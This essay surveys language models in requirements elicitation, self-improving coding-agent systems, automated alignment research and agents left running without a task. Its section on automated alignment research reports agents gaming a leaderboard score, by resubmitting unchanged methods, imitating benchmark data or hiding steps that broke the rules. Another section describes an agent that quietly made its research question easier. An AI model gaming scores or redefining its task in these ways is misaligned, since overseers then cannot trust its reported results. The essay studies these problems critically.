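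A weaker version of their argument is more convincing. A model that consults only itself can confirm its own mistakes, as R-Zero's Solver did when it trained on labels from its own votes. Alhajir and colleagues want to replace human judgment with a number that the system can influence but cannot easily manipulate. In their main example, an agent writes scripts to take over disk space. Scripts that gain space count as correct and become training data, while the rest count as wrong. The paper mentions initial tests but gives no results.

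This check comes from outside the model, but it measures only disk space. A script that freed space by deleting someone's only copy of their financial records would pass. The researchers also suggest using the number of followers on a social media account, and would accept an agent that bought them. People would still have to decide what to measure, and they could not tell from the number whether they had chosen well.

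Ordinary checks are partial too, though they are often good enough. A compiler can reject code with a syntax error, and a test can show that a program gives the right output for a particular input. A model can use both to correct its code without being able to recognise truth in general. But a ticketing program that passes all its tests may still sell the same theatre seat twice if no test covers two people trying to buy it at once.

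## Language models that draft requirements and notice unstated needs

No one can write the missing test for the ticketing program until someone asks what should happen when two buyers want the same seat. Requirements engineers call this work elicitation, and language models now do parts of it.

### How people find out what a system should do

Analysts usually begin by interviewing stakeholders, the people who will use, run or pay for the system. In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) describe four steps: the analyst decides whom to interview and what to ask, holds the interviews, documents the answers, and reconciles the stakeholders' views into one set of requirements. The customer then normally approves the result.

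Interviews miss things because people don't mention what seems obvious to them. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) note that as experts get better at their work, they may become less aware of how they do it. A hairdresser might never mention that she can cut someone else's hair while a client's colour develops, and the booking program would then block out the whole hour. Analysts therefore also watch people work, or put them in unusual situations. In a 2007 study of tents, Joseph Lin and Carolyn Seepersad simulated poor eyesight with a blindfold and stiff fingers with oven mittens.

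Language models can produce a document for most of these steps. In one of the set-ups tested in *iReDev* (2025), a model receives only a statement of the problem and returns a list of user requirements, a diagram of them and a full specification. However, *Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification* (2025) reports that an analyst at an IT consulting company found model-written drafts useful but unreliable on their own, and thought a human-written specification was more accurate and detailed. This is the opinion of one professional.

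### Simulated users

In *Elicitron*, Ataei, Cheong and colleagues (2024) repeated the tent study with a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, in place of the campers. In each of three versions, the model played 20 users and described each of them handling a tent. The model invented the users in two versions, and the researchers made them up in the third. One of the researchers' users was an elderly camper with arthritis, and in that role the model described finding the zip too small to grip and struggling to close the entrance. The model then answered 12 interview questions in each role, one about the ideal tent and 11 about topics such as weight, safety and cost.

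The researchers looked for latent needs, which users find hard to express and designers don't expect. A need counted as latent if it would significantly change the design and fell outside the 11 topics, or if it showed an innovative insight. Two people marked these needs in the answers. On a shared sample, they agreed on 109 phrases, while one marked 21 more and the other marked 24 more.

| Who described the 20 users | Latent needs per user |
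|---|---|
| The model | 8.8 |
| The model, told to avoid typical campers | 9.9 |
| The researchers | 10.9 |

All three averages were higher than the one from the 2007 interviews, but this is weak evidence that simulated users are better than real ones. The earlier study didn't report how much its results varied, so Ataei and colleagues could not test whether the difference was significant. They had also reworded the questions to draw out insights, which were part of what the raters counted. They didn't check the needs with real campers either. When simulating a visually impaired user, for example, the model asked for a floor that slopes gently towards the door, which a blind camper might find helpful or might find uncomfortable to sleep on.

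The researchers also asked the model to pick out latent needs from 40 statements, 20 of which the human raters had marked as latent. Without further guidance, it found 16 of the 20 and wrongly included six others. When it had the raters' criteria and reasoned step by step, it found 19 and wrongly included one. The model can therefore apply a test for latent needs once people have written it.

### Chatbots as interviewers

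Korn and colleagues had a chatbot based on GPT-4o interview people about a new system. In 33 interviews, mostly with computer science students, the interviewee played the owner of a hair and nail salon or the manager of a group of ski resorts. The researchers had listed the requirements in each scenario, 8 for the salon and 12 for the resorts, and checked how many came up in the interviews.

The chatbot worked best with a three-sentence instruction to behave like a real interviewer, drawing out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. With a longer instruction that included detailed guidelines, it drew out fewer requirements but made fewer mistakes, such as asking overlong questions or leaving out the final summary. Participants read each other's transcripts and rated these mistakes. By these ratings, the chatbot made about as many mistakes as trained students had in 18 earlier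 interviews. The comparison didn't cover the share of requirements found, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have found more than 74%.

Shen and colleagues took 20 moments from real interviews about finding flats, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics, and had GPT-4o write one follow-up question for each. Online raters scored these questions slightly higher than the interviewers' own for relevance, clarity and informativeness, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

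In a second test, GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each wrote questions designed to avoid a particular mistake, such as accepting a contradictory answer without asking about it. The 32 judges preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs. But nobody answered the questions, so the test didn't show whether GPT-4o's would get more useful answers.

### Whether coding agents notice that something is missing

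Unlike an interviewer, whose job is to ask questions, a coding agent that receives a vague request has to recognise that it should ask, or it will guess. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 reports of software problems. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, removing details such as error messages, and gave agents either the full or the shortened version. Another model played the user and answered the agents' questions using the full report.

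The mild instruction in the table was that agents could ask if anything was unclear. The strong instruction was that asking was critical to success. A missed gap is a shortened report the agent didn't ask about, and a needless question is a question about a full report.

| Model | Missed gaps, mild | Needless questions, mild | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
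| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Despite its 6%, Llama showed hardly any sign of telling the two versions apart. It was following the instruction to ask, and it also asked questions about 93% of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 did tell them apart, asking questions about 82% of the shortened reports and 3% of the full ones under the strong instruction. Asking also helped. When the researchers required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems from shortened reports as from full ones.

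These gaps were fairly obvious, because the shortened reports left out more than vague reports from real users usually do. Many gaps appear only once work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks with 1,131 such gaps. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers only questions that address one of the gaps.

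When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the programming tasks. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39% and 9%. (Figures elsewhere in the paper differ by up to three points.) It found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but a typical task has about four. If it noticed each one independently, it would find all four only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Its 39% success rate on these tasks is higher partly because a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks.

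Trinh and colleagues selected tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, so the results exaggerate how often a guess would fail in everyday work. But they also show that noticing a need depends heavily on being able to investigate the problem. The share of gaps Opus found fell from 61% to 11% when it could read the request but not explore the database.

Training with a reward for relevant questions improved a smaller model, and the improvement carried over between database and programming tasks. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models often miss necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. Its method gets better results by searching widely for possible questions, then filtering out the unnecessary ones.

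The most realistic of these tests, in *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses 100 software jobs adapted from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent reads the client's incomplete request, asks any number of questions, and then builds the software without further help. A job counts as done only if the software passes every acceptance test. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs, the most of any of the nine models. For two weaker models, the researchers also varied what the agent could find out.

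| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Full requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions therefore made up for more than half of the loss caused by the missing requirements. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the study tests whether they can find out what a client wants, not whether they would think of asking. The clients were also language models with a complete list of requirements, which real clients rarely have. In the original conversations, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came out only after the first quarter of the exchange. The results also call for caution because Upwork employees co-wrote the study and GPT-6 Astra, the winner, helped write the requirements and the tests.

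### Assistants that offer help unasked

In all of these tests, someone had already asked for something. Proactive assistants instead monitor what a person is doing and try to infer what would help. For example, a phone assistant might detect from a message and a calendar entry that a flight moved to the afternoon now conflicts with a meeting, and offer to reschedule the meeting without being asked.

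*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) describes an assistant that does this in two parts. The first part follows the user's actions and notifications, and can only look things up, wait, or propose something. If the user accepts a proposal, it becomes the goal of the second part, which carries it out and reports back when it finishes or finds the task impossible. The assistant notices the need and writes the goal, and the user decides whether to adopt it. This is very similar to the warehouse robot that messages the shift manager about the leak.

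People accept offers of help more often when the system reads them accurately. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a system estimated each person's mental state and used rules to decide when to offer help. People accepted 68% of offers on average when the rules suited them, 44% when the rules were random, and 39% when the rules were deliberately mismatched. The suitable rules also missed fewer of the moments when people said they needed help.

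Acceptance rates can mislead, since people accepted even poorly aimed offers 44% of the time. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) argues that accepting a suggestion doesn't prove that the help was useful, and dismissing one doesn't reveal a permanent preference. A more informative study would test whether people can notice, correct and cancel mistaken help while continuing what they were doing.

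A refusal doesn't prove that the assistant was wrong. *Proactive Computing* (2026) notes that people may reject a technically correct action because it is intrusive or badly timed. *ProAgent* (2025) traces some false alarms to differences between users, and reduces them by building a profile of each user from feedback. Other apparent false alarms may arise because the people who labelled the data don't always agree about when help is needed. What counts as success therefore depends partly on each user's taste, which the assistant has to learn from that user.

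### Needs already in the training text

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the models discover nothing, because they learned from an enormous amount of text that already mentions arthritic campers and clashing appointments. On this view, a model only retrieves needs that people have noticed before.

Some evidence supports this. *Elicitron*'s results don't rule it out, because campers have written a great deal about tents and the model may have learned from the 2007 study. Ataei and colleagues suggest that models have probably encountered many users' needs in training, and they see a possible conflict between predicting likely text and finding unexpected needs. Their model produced aid workers, soldiers and field researchers only when it had access to the users it had already listed, and not when it generated each user separately. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026)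 cites a comparison in which models' descriptions of user needs matched human ones in coverage and style but were less creative and varied, regardless of model size.

The usual reply is that human analysts also work from precedent. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) observes that experienced analysts work through familiar aspects of a website, such as its content and how users interact with it, whereas a model chatting freely asks haphazard questions and misses things. Giving the model an organised list of these aspects raised its score for uncovering implicit requirements by up to 33% across 101 website projects. Precedent can mislead people too. Korn and colleagues mention that analysts may favour information that fits what they already know.

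The freelance jobs are a better answer to the sceptic than that reply, which is fair but shows only that people and models share a limitation. Without contact with the client, the two weaker models completed about one job in twenty, so their training text didn't contain most of what these clients wanted. The models found out much of it by asking. A model may have learned from human writing that refunds need rules, and still discover from this client that only approved cancellations qualify.

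These experiments cannot show a model finding a need that nobody had recognised. Nearly all of them hide a list of requirements and count how many the model recovers. In *ReqElicitGym* (2026), an environment for testing interviewers, the simulated user may reveal only the requirements on the list, so an interviewer that thought of a valuable new one would get no credit. *Elicitron* allows new needs but has no way to tell a good one from a bad one. A proper test would let a model observe people using something unfamiliar, record the needs it predicts, and check later whether those people turned out to have them.

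### Who decides when requirements conflict

The arthritic camper wants a tent that puts itself up, which probably means springs and extra weight, and the long-distance cyclist wants the lightest tent possible. A model can describe both needs and suggest a compromise, or two different tents. But whose need should come first depends on the company's goals, and Ataei and colleagues leave the ranking of latent needs to the designer.

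The same division of work applies to coding agents. About a fifth of the gaps in Trinh and colleagues' tasks are contradictions, such as one document giving administrators a special privilege that another denies them. The agent has to spot the contradiction and ask the simulated colleague, who provides the answer. Li and colleagues similarly used each requirement as the client finally confirmed it, and left out freelancers' proposals that the client never confirmed.

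In practice, whoever suggests requirements has some of the power to decide them. The salon chatbot asked whether the owner would like appointment reminders or a loyalty scheme, and Korn and colleagues found that such questions sometimes steered the conversation. When it asked one interviewee to describe how a customer would make a booking, she said she wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot wrote the description for her. If she approves it, it will be recorded as the client's requirement.

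## AI systems that improve AI systems

A coding agent can work on its own software as it would on a client's, because its instructions, tools and control loop are ordinary files. Agents can also write and run the programs that train other language models, and AI companies now use agents for a growing share of their research.

Improving an AI system involves at least three choices. Suppose a chatbot agrees too readily with its users. The first choice is which problem to fix first, this one or, say, slow replies. The second is a method, such as training the chatbot on conversations in which the user is wrong. The third is a measure of success, such as the share of 200 false statements that the chatbot rejects after training. Current systems are good at choosing a method when they can quickly measure whether it works, but people still make nearly all the other choices.

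### Improvement by proof

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict form of self-improvement called the Gödel machine, a program that searches for proofs about its own code. As *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) summarises it, the machine rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility. It may change any of its software in this way, including, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, the part that searches for proofs. Like the systems in Omohundro's argument, a Gödel machine evaluates each change with the utility function it already has. It can therefore find new methods, but somebody gave it the utility function it started with.

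Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, object that most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a test-running tool designed for one set-up can confuse a coding agent in another. To prove that the tool helps, the machine would have to predict what a language model will do with the tool's messages on tasks it has never seen. A proof also depends on its premises. The delivery robot's specification followed from the facts about braking only until a leaking pipe changed those facts.

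### Improvement by trial

Zhang and colleagues' own system tests each change instead of proving that it will help. It starts with a single coding agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files, which handles only whole files. The system then repeats five steps until it has produced 80 new agents:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
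2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, studies a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts programming tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of problems with a fixed way of scoring them.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

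The choice of parent depends on an agent's score and on how many working offspring it already has:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working offspring)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the total weight. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working offspring | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 17% |
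| B | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 48% |
| C | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 35% |

The system is most likely to choose agent B, although C scores higher, because it has already tried four variations on C. Even A has a reasonable chance of being chosen. Sometimes choosing lower-scoring agents is useful because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. In one run, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

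o1 proposes an improvement after receiving the parent agent's code, a record of its failed attempt and the tests it failed. The proposal has to be useful for any software project, and o1 writes it as a problem report that a software engineer could act on. Some changes let the agent view part of a file and replace specific text without overwriting the rest. Others made it attempt a task several times and use a language model to pick the best solution.

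No person listed these features in advance, so the system writes its own specifications. But the researchers set the requirement that the agent should solve more of the benchmark's tasks.

### What the trials achieved

The researchers ran the system on subsets of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains problem reports from real Python projects, and Polyglot contains exercises in several programming languages. The table compares the starting agent with the best agent that each version of the system produced.

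| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The top score among 80 agents tested on a few dozen tasks is usually partly due to luck, which probably explains the drop from 38.0% on the subset to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score also comes from a subset, so it may be somewhat high.

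The most informative comparison is with a version in which the starting agent makes all the changes, so the agents get better at programming but the agent that modifies them doesn't. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require the modifying agent to get better. Some of it probably did, since about half of the full system's new agents could still edit code, compared with a third when the starting agent made the changes.

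The archive made a larger difference. Without it, one bad change handicaps every later agent. A single run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, roughly twice as much as a run of either the version without self-modification or the version without an archive.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other benchmarks and models. An agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. This makes it less likely that o1 had simply tailored the agents to the tests it saw, and the researchers found no sign of such tailoring when they inspected the changes. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5% on that benchmark, while the starting agent scored 19.0%. But the best Polyglot agent, which had used o3-mini to solve its tasks, scored only about one point higher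 than the starting agent with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the evidence seems weak.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. Zhang and colleagues chose it because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark flawed in September. These faults probably don't account for the gain, because the original and improved agents used the same model on the same tasks. But they do make the 50% score a poor measure of how well the agent repairs software.

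Some variants also raised a score without doing what the researchers wanted.

### Systems that change more of themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and its language models stay fixed. Later systems make more of the process adjustable or use better information to guide it. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) identifies a weakness in basing each change on one agent's attempt at one task, and instead compares several agents' attempts at the same task. For example, if the agents that reproduced a bug before trying to fix it succeeded and the others failed, the comparison would suggest building that habit into the code.

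According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses among agents based on how productive each agent's whole line of descendants is. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes Group-Evolving Agents, a system that picks two parent agents at a time and combines what they have learned from their attempts.

Hyperagents (2026) is the most significant successor for the question of what a system can revise. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, it can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself and has produced gains in more than one field. This gives the system more control over how it looks for improvements, but not necessarily over the test that decides what counts as one. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* makes this distinction in its formal account of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which treats the agents'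 code as part of the changing system and the evaluation results as coming from outside it.

### Agents that repair faults in other models

The changes described so far affect the code around a language model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 retrained models to correct faults in the models' behaviour. The agents worked on ten known alignment failures, in which a model does not act as people intend. These included deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

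People chose the failures and defined each as a specific behaviour. They also chose a model to repair, selected three to five benchmarks for each failure, and set the rules. For example, an agent could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data. Within the rules, it could choose its own method.

Four agents first surveyed the published research on a failure in a model. Five others then worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent wrote a short paper proposing a method before it had any results. Another model checked the code against the rules and the paper. The agent then trained the faulty model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result and added it to a shared leaderboard.

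For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The program combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the three results multiplied together. Consider two methods:

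| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A would rank higher by ordinary average, but B ranks higher by geometric mean because B improves on every benchmark. The researchers chose this formula to discourage methods that do well on only some of the tests. This choice partly determined which methods the agents would find. In a further test, methods developed on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others.

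For all ten failures, training with the best of the agents' methods on the leaderboard improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never encountered. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In an early trial on a leading model, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as the researcher, retrained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the retrained model scored close to the released model on the ten failures. This is a fairly direct case of one AI system improving another, although those scores don't cover all the important aspects of a model's behaviour.

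Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods. The comparison is better evidence of the value of cheap trial and error than of who has better ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

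In another comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas didn't improve the results, so the agents seem able to choose a line of research once people have defined the question precisely. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

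Some agents tried to raise the score without improving the model. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the benchmarks, and others hid steps that broke the rules. Agents with this much freedom over the method effectively have an incentive to manipulate the score.

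### Research without a quick score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that no benchmark could settle. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, and separate funds for experiments. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work.

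One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data that has changed from what it was prepared for. Such a change could make its predictions unreliable.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The literature reviews impressed them, and the agents had carried out all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in rented computers. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

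In the work on changed data, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no signal inside the model would reveal the change. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

That agent had, in effect, changed its question from how to build a detector to whether one was possible. Its six failed attempts don't prove that no detector could work, although such a proof would save others a lot of effort. Revising a question can be good research, but this change made the question easier to answer without serving its original purpose, since anyone who needed a detector would still need one. The instructions may have encouraged the change because they required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had failed.

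The agents also had plenty of feedback. Language models reviewed the drafts through about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews identified many of the faults the authors later found. But they listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Both agents also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool. They left more than half of their language model budget unspent.

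The same model produced strong results for Chen and colleagues and weak ones for Kirgis and colleagues. The studies used different tools and instructions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference in feedback probably matters a great deal. After half an hour of training, Chen's agents received a score they could use to rank methods. The agents in the open-ended test received criticism instead, and had to judge which points were serious enough to require starting again.

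Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for coding agents. This agent improved by finding a real set of changed data to work with, but it made most of the same mistakes and spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days.

This small study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to defend. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The verdicts were so clear that bias probably doesn't explain them, but other questions might suit agents better, and companies have released stronger models since.

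### How laboratories measure automated research

AI companies have far more evidence about agents in everyday research, though they choose what to publish. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system.

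OpenAI measured what its researchers use agents for by dividing the agents' output among six stages of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. All kinds of activity grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. This measure could understate the agents' influence on planning, because choosing between two projects takes far fewer words than writing the code for either. OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities is better evidence of who does the planning.

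Agents also need help with the tasks they receive. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But OpenAI warns that research as a whole is unlikely to speed up as much, because other parts of the process become bottlenecks.

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, rates AI's role in its research on a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

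A person still gives the initial instruction in AL4 work, the quarter of the company's research that Claude "leads", so the word does not mean that Claude decides what to study. AL5 is the first level at which the system would identify a problem itself, decide what work it required, test a solution and put it into use. Anthropic found no work at that level.

The 26% figure is also less exact than it looks. Anthropic used its own models to rate records of its work, including messages between staff. The models had to judge whether Claude did "large parts" of a task or "most" of it, and a consistent error would shift the whole figure. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data comparable to what its employees have. The evaluators could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

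METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the case Anthropic had made in February about the risks of automated research. It concluded that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions. METR had also found earlier that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately.

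Human checking limits how much of this work a company can use. The Decoder reports that code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because agents write code faster than people can read it. The company could let models do more of the reviewing, but those models would then help decide whether the work was good enough.

### Who could choose the measure

People could hand over the choice of measure more safely if they had a reliable way to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this is often missing in alignment research. Its argument runs as follows:

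1. Alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success.
2. People find it hard to judge the results of many of these tasks.
3. Automated research on them may therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.
4. People could then become confident that a system is safe when it isn't.

The argument applies even to an honest agent if it shares its reviewers' blind spots. The third step is more a warning than a prediction, since it depends on how often people and agents make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues accept the concern and chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid it. Their results are therefore weak evidence about research that doesn't yet have a good benchmark.

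A language model might supply the missing judgment. Kirgis and colleagues found that models were better at criticising papers than at writing them, and suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help agents improve quickly, with its verdicts as the measure of success. But both of the agents' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right each time. To find out whether the models can tell good research from bad, someone would have to mix in the original authors' papers and see which the models accept.

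Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a future system could develop its benchmark tasks along with its agents. Language models can already write their own training problems, but R-Zero's falling accuracy shows how this can go wrong when the model also supplies the answers. A coding agent that developed its own benchmark would need some outside check too, since its score could otherwise rise because the tasks had become easier.

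## Language-model agents left running without a task

Even when Claude "leads" a piece of research at Anthropic, a person first gives it a general instruction. Some researchers have run agents without such an instruction to see what they do. A language model runs only when a program calls it, so in these experiments a program calls the model again whenever it stops.

### Projects, self-study and philosophy

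Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each. Szeider told every agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each agent could store and search notes and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. A run lasted ten cycles, and the agent ended each cycle with a note to itself for the next.

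Every agent found something to do, and Szeider sorts the runs into three patterns. Some agents started projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and the rest philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
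| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent decided to study ants, which mark good routes with a scent. Programmers imitate this to find short paths through networks. The agent proposed adding a repellent scent for bad routes, worked out equations for it, and wrote a program to test the idea on a simulated grid. It had chosen both the goal and the test, but it had no way to run the program. Instead, it traced the steps in text, predicted that its method would do well, and found four bugs in its own code.

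A Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading its notes about itself. The agent said the failure was consistent with its nature. For the next test, it would predict only whether its first action would be reflection or communication. The change may be sensible, but it also made the test much easier to pass.

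The operator partly influenced this agent's choice of subject. When the agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Szeider thinks the differences between models reflect their training, and that training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour in general. However, each model had only three runs. The models also ran at a low temperature, which makes repeated outputs more alike, so some of the consistency is to be expected. Temperature can't explain all of it, because Grok 4 produced all three patterns at temperature zero.

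### A small model that chose textbook exercises

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) explicitly told an agent to invent tasks and encouraged it to be curious. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model that could run code and read and write files. When no user gave it a task, it wrote one, solved it, and saved a summary for the next run.

The agent solved its tasks very well but chose them unimaginatively. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, and several programs that recognise perfect or square numbers. These are standard beginners' exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues note that they are common in training data.

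The agent also sometimes saved the result of a task but not the task itself, and then proposed the same task in the next run. Encouraging it to save each task along with its actions and the outcome produced the most varied choices. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

Unlike the Challenger in R-Zero, this agent was not trained to write useful problems or penalized for repeating them. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that the model had never been trained to generate tasks, and they expect such training to help. Their observations are informal and concern one small model, so they are a poor guide to how larger models behave.

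### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. They ran it in the coding assistant Claude Code, which they connected to a character on a simulated island. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of different heights, the tallest of which is the Spire. The agent receives the position and shape of everything as text. It can move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw an object.

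Thirteen agents each ran for 30 hours without a task or a score. Each session began with only the word "Begin". After an hour, the program cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island, but kept the agent's files, including a diary of events and a record of knowledge and techniques.

All thirteen agents started from the same state but spent their time differently. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the latest in its thirtieth. Four built columns at least ten blocks high. One agent used the ring as a basketball hoop, bowled the rock at ten cubes, and spelled out its name. Another arranged the cubes into a different figure almost every hour, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Some agents also rested, replying to each automatic prompt with a single full stop.

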